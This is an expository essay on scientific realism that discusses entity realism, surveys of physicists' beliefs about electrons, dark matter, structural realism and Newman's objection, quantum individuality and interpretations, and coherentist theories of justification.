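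Another reading starts from Hacking's remark that experimental physicists are nearly all realists about the entities they use, and "cannot help being so". If a physicist can't avoid acting as if there were electrons, she is inconsistent unless she believes in them. Miller objects that religious people can't avoid acting as if there were a God, which gives other people no reason to believe in one. Hacking wondered whether good experimenters just have a habit of treating whatever they think about as real. He answered that they believe only in the entities they use, but Miller replies that they may have a habit of treating whatever they *use* as real.

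### What physicists believe

Hacking's remark about experimenters is a factual claim, and philosophers have begun to test such claims. For *Physicists' Views on Scientific Realism* (2024), Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber asked 384 physicists to rate 30 statements from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100 ("This strikes me as exactly right"). "Electrons exist" averaged 85.3. "Phonons exist" averaged 73.2, although a phonon is only a unit of vibration in a solid, which physicists treat as a particle for convenience.

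The experimentalists gave electrons 85.8 and the theorists gave them 85.0. The two groups were also almost equally realist overall. If there were no real difference between them, chance would produce a gap at least as big as the observed one about 97% of the time. Henne and colleagues suggest this might be a reason to reconsider Hacking's argument.

It is some evidence against the idea that handling electrons gives experimentalists a conviction that theorists lack. But the test is weak, because the questionnaire did not ask which entities the respondents had manipulated. An experimentalist who works with telescopes may never have sprayed electrons, while a theorist can believe in electrons because her colleagues spray them every day. A better test would compare physicists who use a certain particle as a tool with physicists who only theorise about it.

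In one respect the answers fit entity realism quite well. Physicists were more confident that electrons exist than that our best theories are at least approximately true (74.0) or that general relativity is true (70.5). One group of 78 physicists gave electrons 86.0 but general relativity 59.2. But some physicists may not have understood the statements as the researchers intended. In another group, 23 of 65 agreed both that electrons exist independently of our theories and that it makes no sense to ask whether they do. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since the researchers emailed people who had published journal articles and asked colleagues to pass the survey on, and physicists who like philosophy were perhaps more likely to reply.

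Beebe, Dellsén and Khalifa (2026), in *Deeper explorations of scientific realism in the wild*, surveyed 777 physicists, biologists, psychologists and anthropologists. Most leaned towards realism, and natural scientists did so more than social scientists. Yet the fields most realist overall were the most sceptical about their own unobservable entities. These findings may be consistent, because a physicist asked about the unobservable entities of physics may think of speculative particles that nobody has detected, as well as electrons.

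Surveys like these can be used to correct careless claims by philosophers about what scientists think. They are also indirect evidence about electrons, since physicists know the experiments better than anyone else. But van Fraassen could accept all of these figures. He agrees that physicists believe in electrons and denies only that physics requires them to, a question on which laboratory experience does not make someone an authority.

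### Causes without true laws

Nancy Cartwright reached a similar position in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) by thinking about explanation. If someone attributes a damp patch on the ceiling to a leaking pipe, but no pipe is leaking, they have not explained the patch. A causal explanation succeeds only if the cause exists, so, as Cartwright puts it, "to accept the explanation is to admit the cause" (quoted in Khalili 2023, *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism*).

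Cartwright thought that fundamental laws were different, because they can be useful in explanations without being true. By Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

But two electrons also repel each other electrically, with a force about 10⁴² times as strong as their gravitational attraction, so the gravitational formula is badly wrong about the actual force. One can reply that the law describes only the gravitational part of the force, but Cartwright doubted that the parts exist in addition to the total.

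Cartwright's point about causes concerns only what we commit ourselves to when we accept a causal explanation, not when we should accept one. A constructive empiricist can use the theory of electrons without accepting that electrons cause anything. Cartwright answered that experimenters can test for a cause directly, by changing it and seeing whether the effects change as they should. The Stanford physicists could do this with electrons, but nobody can change the law of gravitation to see what happens.

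### Electrons without a theory of electrons

The most common objection to entity realism is that nobody can believe in electrons without believing some theory about them. If we take away everything physicists say about electrons, all that is left to believe in is an unknown something. Experimenters also need theory to manipulate electrons. So it seems anyone who is a realist about electrons must also be a realist about theories.

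Hacking replied that experimenters need only "a modest number of home truths", such as the electron's mass, charge and spin. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* how this can be enough. On Putnam's causal account of reference, a physicist can refer to electrons without the right theory of them, as long as she has some low-level knowledge of what they do.

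The niobium experiment shows both the strength of this reply and its limits. To change the charge on the ball in a controlled way, the physicists had to be right that each electron carries a charge of −e. It made no difference whether an electron is a piece of matter, a twist in the aether or a disturbance in a quantum field. But the claim that each electron carries a charge of −e covers all electrons, including those that nobody will ever spray, so it is a small piece of theory. The physicists also relied on the laws for the force on a charged body to measure the ball's charge.

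Hacking's distinction is therefore really between the claims that have to be right for a manipulation to work and more ambitious claims about the same entities, rather than between entities and theories. This is less striking than his slogan but easier to defend, and it explains why belief in electrons could survive when physicists gave up Bohr's orbits.

### Three recent versions

Khalili compares three philosophers who have tried to make entity realism more precise. Bence Nanay responds to the objection about theories by believing even less than Hacking did. He accepts claims about particular things, such as that this ball now has this charge, but he treats general claims about charge or electrons as only useful ways of grouping particular cases. He thinks an experimenter does not need to believe a theory, because she can copy what worked before. Khalili objects that Nanay must then assume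 the particular cases really resemble one another, or it would be hard to see why an earlier success is any guide to the next attempt. Believing in real kinds of property seems no more extravagant than believing in these resemblances.

Matthias Egg develops Cartwright's view. He thinks we should believe in a cause if no other known hypothesis explains the evidence, if the explanation is right about everything observable, and if we can say what it would mean to change the cause. We don't need to be able to make the change ourselves. For example, we cannot alter the moon's mass, but we know how the tides would differ if it were greater.

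Egg's example is the neutrino. In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, some energy seemed to disappear. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an undetected particle carried it away, while Niels Bohr suggested that energy is not always conserved in atomic nuclei. Pauli's hypothesis passes the last of Egg's conditions, because it is clear what would happen if the particle carried away more energy or less. Bohr's fails because it includes no cause. This can't show that Bohr was wrong, because if energy really had not been conserved, there would have been no cause to include.

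Physicists were persuaded that neutrinos exist because Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected them and others later did so by quite different methods. Khalili argues that Egg's conditions fail to explain why this mattered so much, and he draws on Markus Eronen to explain it. Eronen holds that the more independent ways scientists have of detecting, measuring or producing an entity, the more confident we should be that it exists. Hacking similarly trusted what several kinds of microscope all showed. If each method relies on a different theory, we can still believe in the entity even if some of the theories are false.

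Khalili combines these ideas into one criterion. We may take the properties of an unobservable thing as real to the extent that several independent ways of detecting them give evidence from which we can infer those properties and no others. We must also be able to say what it would mean to change them. The words "and no others" bring back the problem of the bad lot, since there may be an explanation that nobody has thought of. Egg thinks this is unlikely when a hypothesis meets all his conditions, but that is a judgement about particular cases, which no criterion can guarantee.

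### Things nobody can manipulate

Hacking accepted that his criterion excludes a good deal. In 1989 he argued against realism about astronomical objects, such as black holes, because nobody can use them as experimental tools. According to Miller, Hacking's view also excludes neutrinos. This is awkward because physicists use the solar neutrinos they detect to investigate the centre of the sun, although they do not manipulate them.

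Khalili's criterion is broader because it requires detection instead of manipulation. It allows belief in gravitational waves, which astronomers first inferred from the radio signals of a pulsar orbiting another star and later detected directly with instruments in the United States and Europe. It excludes the "digamma", a supposed new particle suggested by data from the Large Hadron Collider in 2015, because more data in 2016 showed that the signal was a statistical fluctuation.

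Dark matter is a harder case. For a star in a roughly circular orbit of radius r around the centre of a galaxy, Newton's laws give

v² ≈ GM/r,

where v is the star's speed and M is the mass inside its orbit. If galaxies contained only the matter we can see, the outermost stars should move more slowly than those further in. Astronomers find instead that the speeds level off, so either M includes a great deal of unseen matter or the law is wrong at these distances. On the standard model of cosmology, dark matter makes up 27% of the universe's mass and energy, and ordinary matter only 5%.

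Martens (2022) argues in *Dark Matter Realism* that it is too early to be a realist about dark matter, because physicists know so little about it that the belief would have hardly any content. All the evidence for it is gravitational, and attempts to detect dark matter particles have found nothing. The candidates differ in mass by up to 90 orders of magnitude, and some are not particles at all. Martens compares dark matter with the "factors" that Gregor Mendel proposed in the 1860s to explain inheritance in plants. Biologists later developed this idea into the concept of the gene, but at the time nobody knew whether a factor was a particle, a substance or something else. *Largest-ever survey of physicists puts Standard Model of cosmology under scrutiny*, from the University of Waterloo, reports a distinct lack of consensus among physicists about dark matter.

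Khalili agrees with Martens and concludes that dark matter fails his criterion, because nobody can say what it would mean to change its properties. This conclusion seems hasty, because we can say what would happen if a galaxy contained less dark matter. M would be smaller, and the outer stars would orbit more slowly. That is as clear as the example of the moon and the tides. The more serious difficulty is that dark matter may not be the only possible explanation, since some physicists would rather modify the law of gravity.

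According to *How to be a scientific realist* (Menon 2025), theories of dark matter have done better with clusters of galaxies, while theories of modified gravity have tended to do better with individual galaxies. Each camp treats the data that suit it as the better guide and hopes to explain the rest later. Menon thinks that Martens asks too much of realists. In Menon's view, researchers who disagree about what dark matter is can still all be realists about it if they use the term to describe something in the world and think this use is a reason for their theories' success. Menon does not claim to show that dark matter exists, and leaves open which camp has the better evidence.

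The dispute has also turned to reference. Psillos had proposed that terms such as "electron" refer through a combination of causes and a core description, and in 2024 Vaynberg applied this theory to dark matter. Allzén (2025), in *Dark Matter Realism*, replies that this is a mistake, partly because the theory has metaphysical commitments that philosophers have overlooked.

If physicists ruled out modified gravity, it would be reasonable to believe that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, even if nobody had manipulated any of it. They would know how this matter affects stars and light, but might still know almost nothing about what it is.

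## Structural realism: knowing relations but not natures

Structural realists think our knowledge of everything unobservable is rather like our knowledge of dark matter. Scientists can find out how unobservable things are related to one another and to what people observe, but not what those things are. John Worrall brought this view into the current debate in 1989 because he found the main arguments on both sides persuasive. These were the miracle argument and the argument that scientists have abandoned many successful theories, along with the unobservable things they described, and may one day abandon ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) quotes Worrall's hope of having "the best of both worlds".

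### What survived of Fresnel's theory of light

Worrall's main example is Augustin Fresnel's theory, which had correctly predicted the white spot in the shadow of a disc. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an aether that behaved like an elastic solid. In the 1820s he worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Let i be the angle between the arriving ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r the angle between that line and the ray that continues inside the glass. Let I be the amplitude, or greatest strength, of the vibration in the arriving ray, and R its amplitude in the reflected ray. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the rays, and ignoring a matter of sign,

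R/I = tan(i − r)/tan(i + r).

Suppose such light meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees. Inside the glass its angle is about 28 degrees, so R/I is tan 17°/tan 73°, or about 0.09. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects a little under 1% of this light. If the light arrives at about 56 degrees instead, i and r add up to 90 degrees, tan(i + r) becomes infinite, and the reflection disappears. Light that vibrates at right angles to the plane follows a different equation and is still reflected, so a photographer can remove the glare from a shop window with a polarising filter.

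The same equation follows from the electromagnetic theory that James Clerk Maxwell developed in the 1860s. Maxwell still believed in a medium, though not Fresnel's elastic solid, and later physicists gave up the medium altogether. The angles, the ratio and the rule about brightness stayed the same, and light still oscillated at right angles to its direction of travel. But Fresnel took I and R to measure how strongly the parts of the aether vibrate, while physicists today take them to measure the strength of an electric field, with nothing material moving from side to side. Worrall concluded that Fresnel's success was no miracle, because Fresnel was right about the structure of light even though he was wrong about its nature.

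Equations rarely survive a change of theory so neatly. More often they survive as approximations within a limited range. Thomson, for example, used Newton's second law, which Einstein's theory of relativity later corrected. For a force at right angles to a particle's motion, the correction replaces the mass m with m/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the speed Thomson found, the correction is about 0.4%, far less than his other errors.

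The surviving structure need not be mathematical. Chemists who believed in phlogiston thought that burning, breathing and calcination (heating metals in air until they turn to powder) were the same kind of process, and that smelting was the reverse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, chemists kept this classification when they replaced phlogiston with oxygen.

This continuity is weaker evidence for realism than it seems. Dieks argues in *Science and scientific realism* that a new theory must reproduce the old one's successes, so we should expect some of the old structure to survive even if neither theory is right about anything unobservable. Van Fraassen could accept Fresnel's equation as a rule about angles and brightness, which people can observe. Chakravartty (2004) notes in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism* that opponents of realism also agree that the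 equations describe reality in some sense. Stemeroff (2022) explains that someone could dismiss the structure's survival as a matter of convenience unless the structure marks a respect in which both theories represent the same reality.

So a structural realist has to claim that the equation gives the correct brightness and also that something unobservable in the light has amplitudes in this ratio. How much the second claim adds depends on what she means by structure.

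### The pattern of hidden causes

Worrall traced his view to Henri Poincaré, who described in *Science and Hypothesis* an onlooker who sees scientists abandon one theory after another, "ruins piled upon ruins", and decides that theories are worthless. Poincaré thought this scepticism superficial. He held that the abandoned theories had captured true relations between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes", and that only the pictures of those objects had changed.

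Bertrand Russell reached a similar view by thinking about perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that we infer the causes of our perceptions instead of perceiving them directly. If a woman hears two different notes at once, two different stimuli must have reached her ear. When she hears a rising scale, she can infer that the stimuli form a series in the same order, but not what they are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from other people.

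On Russell's definition, two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one collection are related exactly when their partners in the other are. In Newman's example, we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line if those people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

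Grover Maxwell, the philosopher who invented the story about crobes, applied Russell's idea to scientific theories in *Structural realism and the meaning of theoretical terms* (1970). He held that a theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that…", expresses what scientists can know about unobservable things. They can know that electrons exist and how electrons relate to other things, but not what electrons are like in themselves. Philosophers call this view epistemic structural realism.

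### Newman's objection

Suppose Anna knows Ben, Ben knows Cara, Cara knows Dan, and Dan knows Anna, but Anna doesn't know Cara and Ben doesn't know Dan. If we draw this group with dots and lines, we get a ring. Now suppose all a physicist knows about four unobservable events is that some relation connects them in a ring.

Newman pointed out that this is hardly any knowledge at all. Any four things, such as a coin, a spoon, a key and a stamp, are connected in a ring by the relation that holds between the coin and the spoon, the spoon and the key, the key and the stamp, and the stamp and the coin, but between no other pair. Russell counted any set of pairs as a relation, so this one exists whatever the four things are like, and so does every relation formed by other pairs of them. What the physicist knows about her four events therefore follows from there being four of them.

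The same is true of any structure W on any number n of points. We can pair any n objects with the points, in any order, and call two objects related whenever their points are. This relation has the structure W. So if we learn that some relation gives n objects the structure W, we learn only how many objects there are.

Russell accepted the point. In a letter that Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote at length, he told Newman that his statements that we know only the structure of the physical world were "either false or trivial". He added that he had not really meant them, because he had always assumed that some relations we perceive, such as overlapping in space and time, also hold between events that nobody perceives. (Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the text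 of the letter.)

Demopoulos and Friedman showed that Grover Maxwell's version has the same problem. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are enough objects. In the toy theory of electrons, for example, glowing could play the part of electrons. Someone who believes only a theory's Ramsey sentence therefore believes little more than a constructive empiricist does.

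A natural reply is that a mere list of pairs, such as coin and spoon, is not a real relation. Newman had considered this, and called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. But suppose we name four objects a, α, β and γ, and the structure in question links a with each of the others and contains no other links. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" has this structure, and it is trivial but not fictitious in Newman's sense. We would like to say that only important relations count, but someone who knows only which things a hidden relation connects can't know whether it is important.

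Carnap faced the same problem in 1928. He proposed to count only "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience, and to treat foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman think it absurd to count foundedness as part of logic, and they are surely right, since no logician could discover by logic alone which relations are natural.

### Repairs and what they cost

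In *Is Structure Not Enough*, Votsis describes Newman's challenge as the argument that the claim that we know only structure is either trivial or false. It is trivial if we know only that some relation has a certain form, and false if we also know which relation it is.

Worrall and Elie Zahar replied that only our knowledge of unobservable things is purely structural. A Ramsey sentence keeps the ordinary meanings of words for observable things, so it makes predictions that could be false. This is correct, but Demopoulos and Friedman had already allowed for it. They argued that the sentence adds almost nothing to those predictions. Worrall and Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content and maintain that this is enough for a form of realism, though most realists wanted more.

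Michael Redhead replied that hidden relations can be real even if we know only their form. That may be true, but structural realists claim to know something about these relations, and Newman's point was that knowing their form tells us very little about them.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested keeping any word that applies to both observable and unobservable things, such as "has mass". Keeping these words lets a theory make claims that are not trivial. Some relation is bound to put four particles in an order, but each particle need not be heavier than the one before, since they might all weigh the same. The drawback is that we then know electrons have mass in the same sense as tables, which is knowledge of what they are like. Words that apply only to unobservable things also remain a problem. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives the example of "colour charge", a property of quarks that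 has nothing to do with colour.

Other philosophers would limit the Ramsey sentence to relations that are natural or that matter causally. To do this, a structural realist has to know which relations those are, and that is not knowledge of structure. *Ramsey equivalence* presents a further difficulty. If a Ramsey sentence captured the whole structure of a theory, two theories would have the same structure whenever their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. One way of limiting the relations makes this test too strict, so that theories count as different in structure even when each can define all the other's terms. A looser way counts too many theories as equivalent and may bring back Newman's problem.

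Chakravartty thinks that scientists discover concrete structures, not just abstract ones. A blueprint and a house share an abstract structure, but they are made of different things in different relations, so their concrete structures differ. The concrete structures that scientists discover are relations between causal properties. A body's mass, for example, disposes it to accelerate in a certain way when something pushes it. Newman's objection does not apply to this view, because causal relations are more than lists of pairs. But Chakravartty accepts that anyone who knows such relations also knows something about the natures of the things related. David Papineau had complained that restricting belief to structure in such a broad sense is no restriction at all. Chakravartty answers that careful realists had already been moving towards structuralism without saying so.

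This seems the best of the repairs, although it abandons the claim that we know nothing of natures. Frank Jackson believes something like the view that an electron has a further, hidden nature behind everything it does, and concludes that "we know next to nothing about the intrinsic nature of the world". But we also know the mass of a table only through what the table does. If this counts as ignorance, it applies to tables too, and is no reason for special doubts about electrons.

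### Whether electrons are individuals

James Ladyman had a different complaint about the epistemic version. A Ramsey sentence removes the names of unobservable entities but, as Hempel had pointed out, still implies that they exist, so it is not much help when scientists decide that there are no such entities. In 1998 Ladyman argued that structural realists should change their view of what exists, not only of what we can know. He and Steven French developed this idea into ontic structural realism, which treats relations as at least as fundamental as things. In the most radical version, there are no individual things. Michael Esfeld defends a milder version, in which things exist but all their properties are relations to other things.

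Their main evidence comes from quantum physics. Two coins, each in a left or a right box, can be arranged in four ways: both left, both right, the first left and the second right, or the reverse. Suppose the boxes instead contain two electrons with the same spin, and each box allows only one quantum state. Physicists count the last two arrangements as one, because swapping two electrons does not produce a new state. They exclude the first two, because two electrons can't be in the same state. Only one arrangement is left, and physicists have to count this way to make correct predictions about atoms and metals.

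Two electrons in the lowest state of an atom show what is so strange about this. Physicists write their combined spin state as

(|↑⟩₁|↓⟩₂ − |↓⟩₁|↑⟩₂)/√2.

The arrows stand for spin up and spin down along some direction, and the numbers label the electrons. If physicists measure both spins along that direction, they always get opposite results, but neither electron has a definite spin of its own in this state. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 only changes the sign of the whole expression, which doesn't affect any predictions. So whatever is true of one electron is also true of the other.

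According to a principle associated with Leibniz, two different things can't have all the same properties. French and Redhead argued in 1988 that, given this principle, either electrons are not individuals or each has an extra feature that makes it the one it is and that no experiment could detect. Physics fits both options, and French and Ladyman took this as a reason for realists to believe in the structure and stop treating individuals as fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chakravartty's reply that the same choice arises for everyday objects. Nobody has settled what makes a table the individual it is, but we still believe in tables.

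Simon Saunders argues that two electrons can be distinct without hidden features. They have opposite spins, and nothing can have a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two of them. Dieks objects that this assumes the labels in the formula stand for separate particles. On the usual interpretation, opposite measurement results are evidence about the pair as a whole, not about a relation that already held between two objects. In *A Realist Approach to Quantum Individuality*, de Ronde and Klarreich (2025) describe this dispute and the rival view of Décio Krause, who has devised a version of set theory for collections with a definite number of members, none of which has an identity. As a rough analogy, a bank account can contain two pounds, but it makes no sense to ask which of them came from last month's wages. De Ronde and Klarreich reject the views of Krause and Dieks because they think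 both still assume that quantum mechanics is about tiny particles.

The usual objection to the radical version of ontic structural realism is that a relation needs things to relate, as acquaintance needs people. Van Fraassen adds that the view removes the difference between physics and mathematics, since a ring of acquaintances differs from a ring in geometry because it has people in it. Defenders can reply that the related things are themselves structures, or that they exist without being individuals. The evidence from physics supports at most the second reply. For example, the physicists who sprayed the niobium ball changed its charge by one electron at a time, and they needed to know how many electrons they had added but not which ones.

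### What physicists know about an electron

Interchangeability is only part of what physicists and philosophers dispute about electrons. In textbook quantum mechanics, a wave function ψ describes the state of an electron, and |ψ(x)|² gives the probability of finding it at the position x. For slow electrons, and leaving out spin, the wave function obeys Schrödinger's equation. In one dimension, for an electron of mass m and charge −e in an electric potential V,

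iħ ∂ψ/∂t = −(ħ²/2m) ∂²ψ/∂x² − eVψ,

where ħ is a constant of nature. When someone measures the electron's position, the wave function is supposed to stop obeying this equation and jump, or collapse, to a narrow peak around one place. Allori and Bricmont (2025), in *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory*, ask why measurements should differ from other physical processes, and what happened before there was anyone to make them.

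They prefer the theory that Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952. In Bohm's theory, an electron always has a definite position X, and the wave function never collapses but guides the electron's motion:

dX/dt = (ħ/m) Im[(∂ψ/∂x)/ψ].

The expression in brackets is evaluated at X, and Im means its imaginary part. If |ψ|² gives the chances of different starting positions, it also gives the chances of different positions at all later times, so Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as the textbook one. When physicists fire electrons at a screen with two slits, the electrons build up a pattern of bands on a second screen. This pattern seems to require something to pass through both slits. In the textbook theory, an electron has no definite position as it passes the slits, whereas in Bohm's it goes through one slit and the wave goes through both.

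The many-worlds interpretation also does without collapse, but adds no definite positions. If a measurement has two possible results, both happen, each in its own branch of the world, and the branches no longer noticeably affect each other. Defenders of the interpretation expect the same experimental results that the textbook theory predicts, though critics doubt that these defenders can make sense of probabilities if every result occurs.

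Collapse theories, by contrast, change Schrödinger's equation and so make some different predictions. In the version that GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed in 1986, each particle's wave function collapses at random, on average about once in 300 million years. This is far too rare to notice in one electron. But a visible object contains so many particles that a collapse happens in any tiny fraction of a second, and each one gives the whole object a fairly definite position. Large enough objects should therefore not produce bands like those of the electrons, even if experimenters isolate them perfectly. The collapses should also warm matter very slightly and make it give off faint radiation. Physicists have looked for such effects without finding them, and have ruled out some versions of the theory.

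On all these accounts, an electron has a charge of about −1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs and a mass of about 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, and a measurement of its spin along any direction gives either ħ/2 or −ħ/2. The accounts differ on whether the electron has a position when no one measures it, whether its wave function ever collapses, and whether a measurement has one result or many. They also differ on whether measuring the spin reveals a property the electron already had. In Bohm's theory, for example, the result depends partly on the apparatus.

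Dieks uses Bohm's theory against structural realists. In standard quantum mechanics, we can add any two states of a system to get another, as with waves. But Bohm's theory also includes particles with definite positions and velocities, and it makes no sense to add their states. The two theories make the same predictions but differ in structure, so someone who believes only in structure must still choose between them.

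A structural realist can answer that she believes only in the structure the theories share. Allori and Bricmont note that the theories share much of their mathematics, including the wave function. Schrödinger's equation holds exactly in Bohm's theory and the many-worlds interpretation, and very nearly in collapse theories. But by Newman's argument, we would know little if we knew only that some quantities or other satisfy this equation. Physicists also know that the e in the equation is the same charge that bends a beam in Thomson's tube and changes the force on a niobium ball.

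Structural realists are right that the word "particle" suggests more than anyone knows. Physicists can predict very accurately how far an electric field will bend a beam of electrons, but they do not know whether an electron in the beam has a definite position before it hits a screen.

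## Coherentism: whether beliefs can justify one another

Physicists know the charge of the electron only because they trust their instruments, and they trust their instruments partly because of what they believe about electricity. If asked why he thought cathode rays were charged particles, Thomson could have answered that the glowing patch moved when he connected the plates to a battery. If asked how he knew that this produced an electric field, he could have cited the laws of electricity. If asked why he accepted those laws, he could have cited earlier experiments, which relied on other instruments. In what philosophers call the regress problem, the reasons either go on forever, return to a belief already in question, or stop.

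Nobody seems to have infinitely many reasons for anything, and someone who argues in a circle seems to prove nothing. Foundationalists conclude that the reasons stop at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Descartes wanted basic beliefs to be self-evident, but empiricists have usually based them on experience. They would say that Thomson's reasons ended with his seeing the patch move. Coherentists reply that no belief is basic and that beliefs justify one another.

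### Whether an experience can be a reason

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the appeal to experience in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Many empiricists had held that knowledge begins when a person senses something simple, such as a patch of green. Sellars pointed out that people know facts, such as the fact that the patch is green. A patch is not a fact, so sensing one is not the same as knowing something. The sensation also cannot serve as a premise, because it cannot be true or false.

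A foundationalist can answer that Thomson saw *that* the patch was green. Seeing that something is so can support other beliefs, but Sellars argued that it also depends on them. He imagined a shop assistant who calls a blue necktie green because of the shop's new electric light. The assistant has to learn the conditions in which things look the colour they are. For Sellars, a person who says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that such remarks, in such conditions, are a reliable sign of something green. An experience is therefore either a bare sensation, which cannot be a reason, or a judgement, which relies on other knowledge. Sellars used the phrase "the myth of the given" for the belief that an experience can be a reason without relying on anything else. In a passage that McDowell quotes, he wrote that to call a state knowledge is to place it "in the logical space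 of reasons".

The argument is convincing against treating a sensation as a premise, but it does not show that sensations are irrelevant to justification. Suppose two people have the same background beliefs and both believe that the patch has moved, one because she looked and the other because he guessed. Her belief is surely better justified than his. Many foundationalists now claim only that experience gives a belief some support, which other evidence can outweigh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Donald Davidson complained in 1986 that foundationalists had never explained how experience could justify a belief.

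### The ship and the web

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle, had already denied in 1932 that science rests on reports of experience that no one can revise. He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, because they can never take it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it. In the same way, scientists may reject a report of observation that conflicts with everything else they accept. Thomson did something similar when he distrusted the low values of m/e from two of his tubes.

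W. V. Quine, who was fond of Neurath's ship, described our beliefs in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. He later called them a web. He extended Duhem's point about testing from physics to all our beliefs, including mathematics and logic, and thought we could keep any belief if we changed enough others.

Neither image explains what justifies a belief. Laurence BonJour tried to explain this in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He argued that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a particular belief is justified by its place in the system. He denied that justification passes along a line from one belief to the next.

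Coherence requires more than consistency. "Thomson worked in Cambridge" and "Grass is green" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other. A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest, which hardly ever happens outside mathematics. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis required only that the rest make each belief more probable. In the encyclopedia's example, John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the kind of gun the robber used, and put a large sum in the bank the next day. None of these statements follows from the other two, but any two of them make the third more likely. BonJour added that a system is less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains unexplained anomalies.

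BonJour gave no rule for combining these standards into an overall verdict. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), Norton argues that it is a mistake to judge the system as a whole. A single grade for the coherence of quantum mechanics, for example, would be misleading about both its strong and its disputed parts. The theory accounts extremely well for the light that atoms emit, but physicists still disagree about what happens in a measurement. Their disagreement is a reason to be unsure whether wave functions collapse, but not to doubt the theory's account of the light.

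### Coherent fictions

According to the isolation objection, if coherence is only a relation among beliefs, a system of beliefs can be highly coherent and have no connection with the world. The events in a good detective novel are consistent, and its clues and motives explain one another, but nobody takes this as evidence that the murder happened. Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, complained in 1934 that anyone who made coherence the only test of truth would have to count a consistent fairy tale as no less true than a chemistry book. There can also be many coherent systems that contradict one another, just as another novelist could keep all the clues and change the murderer.

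Norton describes a real choice of this kind that chemists once faced. John Dalton, who published his atomic theory in 1808, knew that 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to make water. If an oxygen atom is 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, water contains equal numbers of each, so its formula is HO. Conversely, if the formula is HO, an oxygen atom is 8 times as heavy. Given the measured weights, each claim fully supports the other. Dalton accepted both, but both are false. The formula H₂O and a ratio of 16 fit together just as well. Chemists took about half a century to settle the matter and needed other evidence to do so, such as the densities of gases.

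### Letting observation in

BonJour agreed that a system of beliefs about the world needs input from the world. He noted that people simply find themselves with some beliefs, such as that there is a red book on the desk, without inferring them from anything. He called these beliefs cognitively spontaneous, but insisted that it still takes an argument to justify them. Roughly, it goes:

1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
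2. The lighting is normal, and I have not taken any hallucinogenic drugs.
3. Spontaneous visual beliefs are likely to be true in such conditions.
4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

Since the premises are also beliefs, an observation justifies nothing without support from the rest of the system, as Sellars had argued. BonJour then added the Observation Requirement, which says that a system can be justified only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are reliable. He argued that if such a system stays coherent for a long time as new observations come in, the best explanation is that it is at least roughly true.

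Haack (1992), in *Coherentism Discomposed*, found that the Observation Requirement could mean two things. It might require only that people *believe* that they have spontaneous beliefs and that these are reliable. A thorough enough fantasist could meet that condition without ever looking at the world, so the isolation objection would still apply. Or it might require that people really have such beliefs, prompted by their senses. That would guarantee input from the world, but justification would then depend on something besides relations among beliefs, and the theory would no longer be coherentist. BonJour later gave up coherentism, calling it "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (1999, quoted in Norton).

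Haack's own theory, foundherentism, draws on both foundationalism and coherentism. Experience helps to justify beliefs, but no belief has to get its justification from experience alone, and beliefs support one another throughout. She compares this to a crossword, in which an entry has to fit both its clue, which corresponds to experience, and the entries that cross it. A detective novel is like a completed grid with no clues. Neurath's sailors are like a solver who may rub out any entry but not all of them at once.

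Paul Thagard, who judges claims mainly by how well they explain one another, likewise gives reports of observation some credibility of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies this as a weak form of foundationalism. The label seems fair, but granting observation this credibility is worthwhile. Coherentists who do so have to give up the claim that coherence alone is enough to justify beliefs, but they can still say that every report of observation is open to revision.

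### Support in both directions

Norton thinks that the facts of a mature science support one another in no single order, though he does not consider himself a coherentist. He prefers to picture science as an arch, in which each stone depends partly on stones higher up and on the other side. People often picture it instead as a tower, with observations at the bottom, modest generalisations above them, and broader ones at the top.

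Norton's reason is that no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones. Each good inference needs a fact about its own subject to license it. Marie Curie could infer the form of all radium chloride crystals from a few samples because each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. But that fact needs evidence too, and so does whatever fact licenses the inference from that evidence, so the regress returns. Norton thinks that following it leads from one science to another rather than to ever more general principles.

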